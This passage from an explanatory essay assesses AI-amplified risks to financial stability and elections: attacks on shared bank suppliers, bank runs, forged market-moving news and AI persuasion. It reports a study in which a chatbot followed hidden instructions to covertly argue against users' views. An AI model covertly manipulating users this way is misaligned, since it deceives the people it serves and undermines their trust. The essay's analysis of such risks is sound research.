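An attacker may be able to disrupt many banks by attacking a company that serves them, without entering any of the banks. Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated an attack on a company that provides services to several large and medium-sized banks, in which all its clients stopped sending payments at once. On average, 60 per cent of banks by assets became impaired. In 2020, Finastra, a supplier of payment services, disconnected its servers to stop what appears to have been a ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access as a result.

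A supplier of this kind is a shared flaw. If 20 banks move from separate suppliers to one equally reliable supplier, each bank has the same number of outages on average, but all 20 now go offline together when the supplier fails. This matters if the financial system can cope with losing two banks at once but not 20.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, makes a similar distinction in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It writes that stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and rarely overlapping. Cheaper automated attacks could threaten both conditions. Many separate attacks would first raise the total loss, then damage the whole system if too many institutions were in trouble at once.

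Other international bodies have reached similar conclusions. In an International Monetary Fund note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are less worried about new kinds of attack than about AI finding and exploiting the same weakness at many institutions within a short time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in an August 2026 letter to the G20 countries that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). According to the FSB's press release, Bailey wants financial institutions to make sure they can recover from attacks and that their critical suppliers are resilient.

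In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate that the AI for each attempt at a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. They also warn that banks may free ride on one another's searches for flaws in shared software, and recommend that institutions coordinate these searches and share what they find.

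### How a small loss becomes a run

A theft that a bank could easily afford may still destroy it if depositors lose confidence. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It has 20 in cash and 85 in loans, but would get only half the loans' value if it had to sell them quickly.

If depositors withdraw 20, the bank pays them in cash. If they withdraw 25, it must sell loans worth 10 to raise the last 5. Its remaining loans are worth 75, just enough to repay the 75 it owes the depositors who waited. The bank therefore fails if more than 25 per cent of deposits leave.

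Now suppose thieves steal 2 of the bank's cash. The bank still has 103 to cover deposits of 100, so no depositor loses anything if everybody stays calm. But the bank now fails if depositors withdraw more than 21 per cent of deposits. A depositor who expects withdrawals to exceed that should withdraw too, since those who wait may not get all their money back. Everyone staying and everyone running are both Nash equilibria. As in the weakest-link experiments, people can reach the good result only if they trust enough of the others.

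News of a theft can therefore do more damage than the theft itself. The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 did not involve hacking, but it shows how fast customers can react to bad news. The day after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of investments, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and people whose savings are fully insured have much less reason to withdraw them in a panic.

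Eisenbach and colleagues explain that a cyberattack could weaken or spread a bank run. If the attack stops a bank from paying anyone, customers gain nothing by being first in the queue. But they may withdraw from parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks that they fear have the same problem. Those banks may not know whether they are affected, because intruders can stay hidden for months.

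In one of the ESRB's hypothetical AI scenarios, criminals attack many small banks. Most suffer only minor losses, but their customers move money to larger banks because they fear being next. The losses from theft add up, while the loss of confidence can push a bank over its threshold. The ESRB doesn't estimate how likely this is, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a cyberattack causing a run on a major bank.

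### Can one forged message be enough?

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1 per cent within minutes. The agency's staff and the White House quickly said the report was false, and the index recovered in less than ten minutes.

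Getting the message out was a weakest-link problem, because one captured account was enough to reach millions of people and the programs that trade on news. One believable denial was then enough to correct it for everyone, which made correction a best-shot problem and kept the fall in prices to a few minutes. But the denial did not undo the trades made in those minutes. Someone who sold $100,000 of shares at the bottom lost about $1,000, which the buyer gained.

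AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce, but this doesn't necessarily make them harder to correct. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on social media. Shares dipped by about 0.3 per cent, then recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

A forged message, such as a fake payment order, can do lasting harm if people act on it before the correction arrives and can't undo what they did. In 2016, thieves sent false payment messages in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and moved more than $100 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tried to transfer nearly $1 billion, but most of the transfers did not go through. Access to one bank's systems was enough to begin the theft, but the losses grew with each successful order.

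A rumour about a bank could be worse, because it can come true if enough people believe it. If a forged announcement persuades 30 per cent of depositors in the earlier example to withdraw their money, the bank really is in danger. Disproving the announcement would not bring the money back, and the remaining depositors would still have a good reason to withdraw theirs. A single message could then work as a one-breach attack if enough depositors acted on it to cross the threshold before anyone could correct it.

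### Covert persuasion and open persuasion

Most attempts to influence the public need many messages. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could gradually change people's opinions without telling them it was trying to.

The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their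 view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The margin of error around the covert result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this question alone the true effect could be zero. There was a small effect on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions.

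Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But even the people who saw the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

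The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose users or get caught. The hidden instruction would be a kind of shared flaw because all users would receive it, but this also means one outside auditor who noticed the slant could warn everybody.

### AI against expert persuaders

Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's agreement with a political statement by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they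 did. These figures are average movements along a scale, so they are not comparable with the 21 points in the basic income study, which are a change in the share of people on one side.

The AI's main advantage was how much information it could give. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and people were poor at telling which claims were false.

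The AI could also get people to give away money. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted to influence an election would therefore do best to have these conversations shortly before it.

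They would also have to get people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. But survey participants have agreed to read what the researchers show them. Advertisements reach people who never asked for them, while a long political conversation only happens if the person is willing to have it.

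Under summation, reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If an open conversation has 21 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, it has to reach only about 5 per cent as many people to have the same total effect. Even that may be difficult, because about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

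### Small shifts and close elections

Votes add up, but the winner of an election takes office whatever the margin. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of Bush's voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won.

Suppose 10 million people vote, half of them use the same chatbot, and the chatbot persuades 1 per cent of its users to switch candidates. Each of those 50,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 100,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. That would reverse a lead of half a point but not a lead of three points.

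An attacker usually can't know in advance how close an election will be. If every result from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point victory is equally likely, a 1-point change in the margin reverses the outcome 5 per cent of the time, and a 2-point change does so 10 per cent of the time. Small shifts therefore raise the attacker's chance of success roughly in proportion to their size, even though the result itself depends on a threshold.

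The assumption that 1 per cent of users switch is probably too high for a real election. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, while a campaign for one candidate gains few votes from people who already support that candidate. Rival campaigns can also use AI, and their efforts may largely cancel out if they are equally persuasive and reach the same people. Still, Velez and colleagues say that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

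### Which rule fits, and what remains unknown

| Attack | Rule that fits best | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individual customers | Summation | How much criminals would have stolen without AI |
| Stopping a very large bank or a shared supplier | Close to weakest link | How likely AI makes a successful attack, and how well emergency lending would contain it |
| Stopping many small banks | Threshold | How many failures the system could absorb at once |
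| Causing a bank run | Threshold | A well-documented run that began with a cyberattack |
| False news that moves markets | One breach is enough, but the effect is usually brief | How often a correction comes too late |
| Changing voters' minds | Summation of votes, with a threshold for victory | The effect of AI persuasion on votes in real elections |

In October 2025, the FSB told the G20 that limited data and a lack of transparency made banks' dependence on outside AI suppliers particularly difficult to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The ESRB adds that the EU's register of technology suppliers may miss the suppliers' suppliers. Regulators may therefore believe that two banks would fail independently when both rely on the same software.
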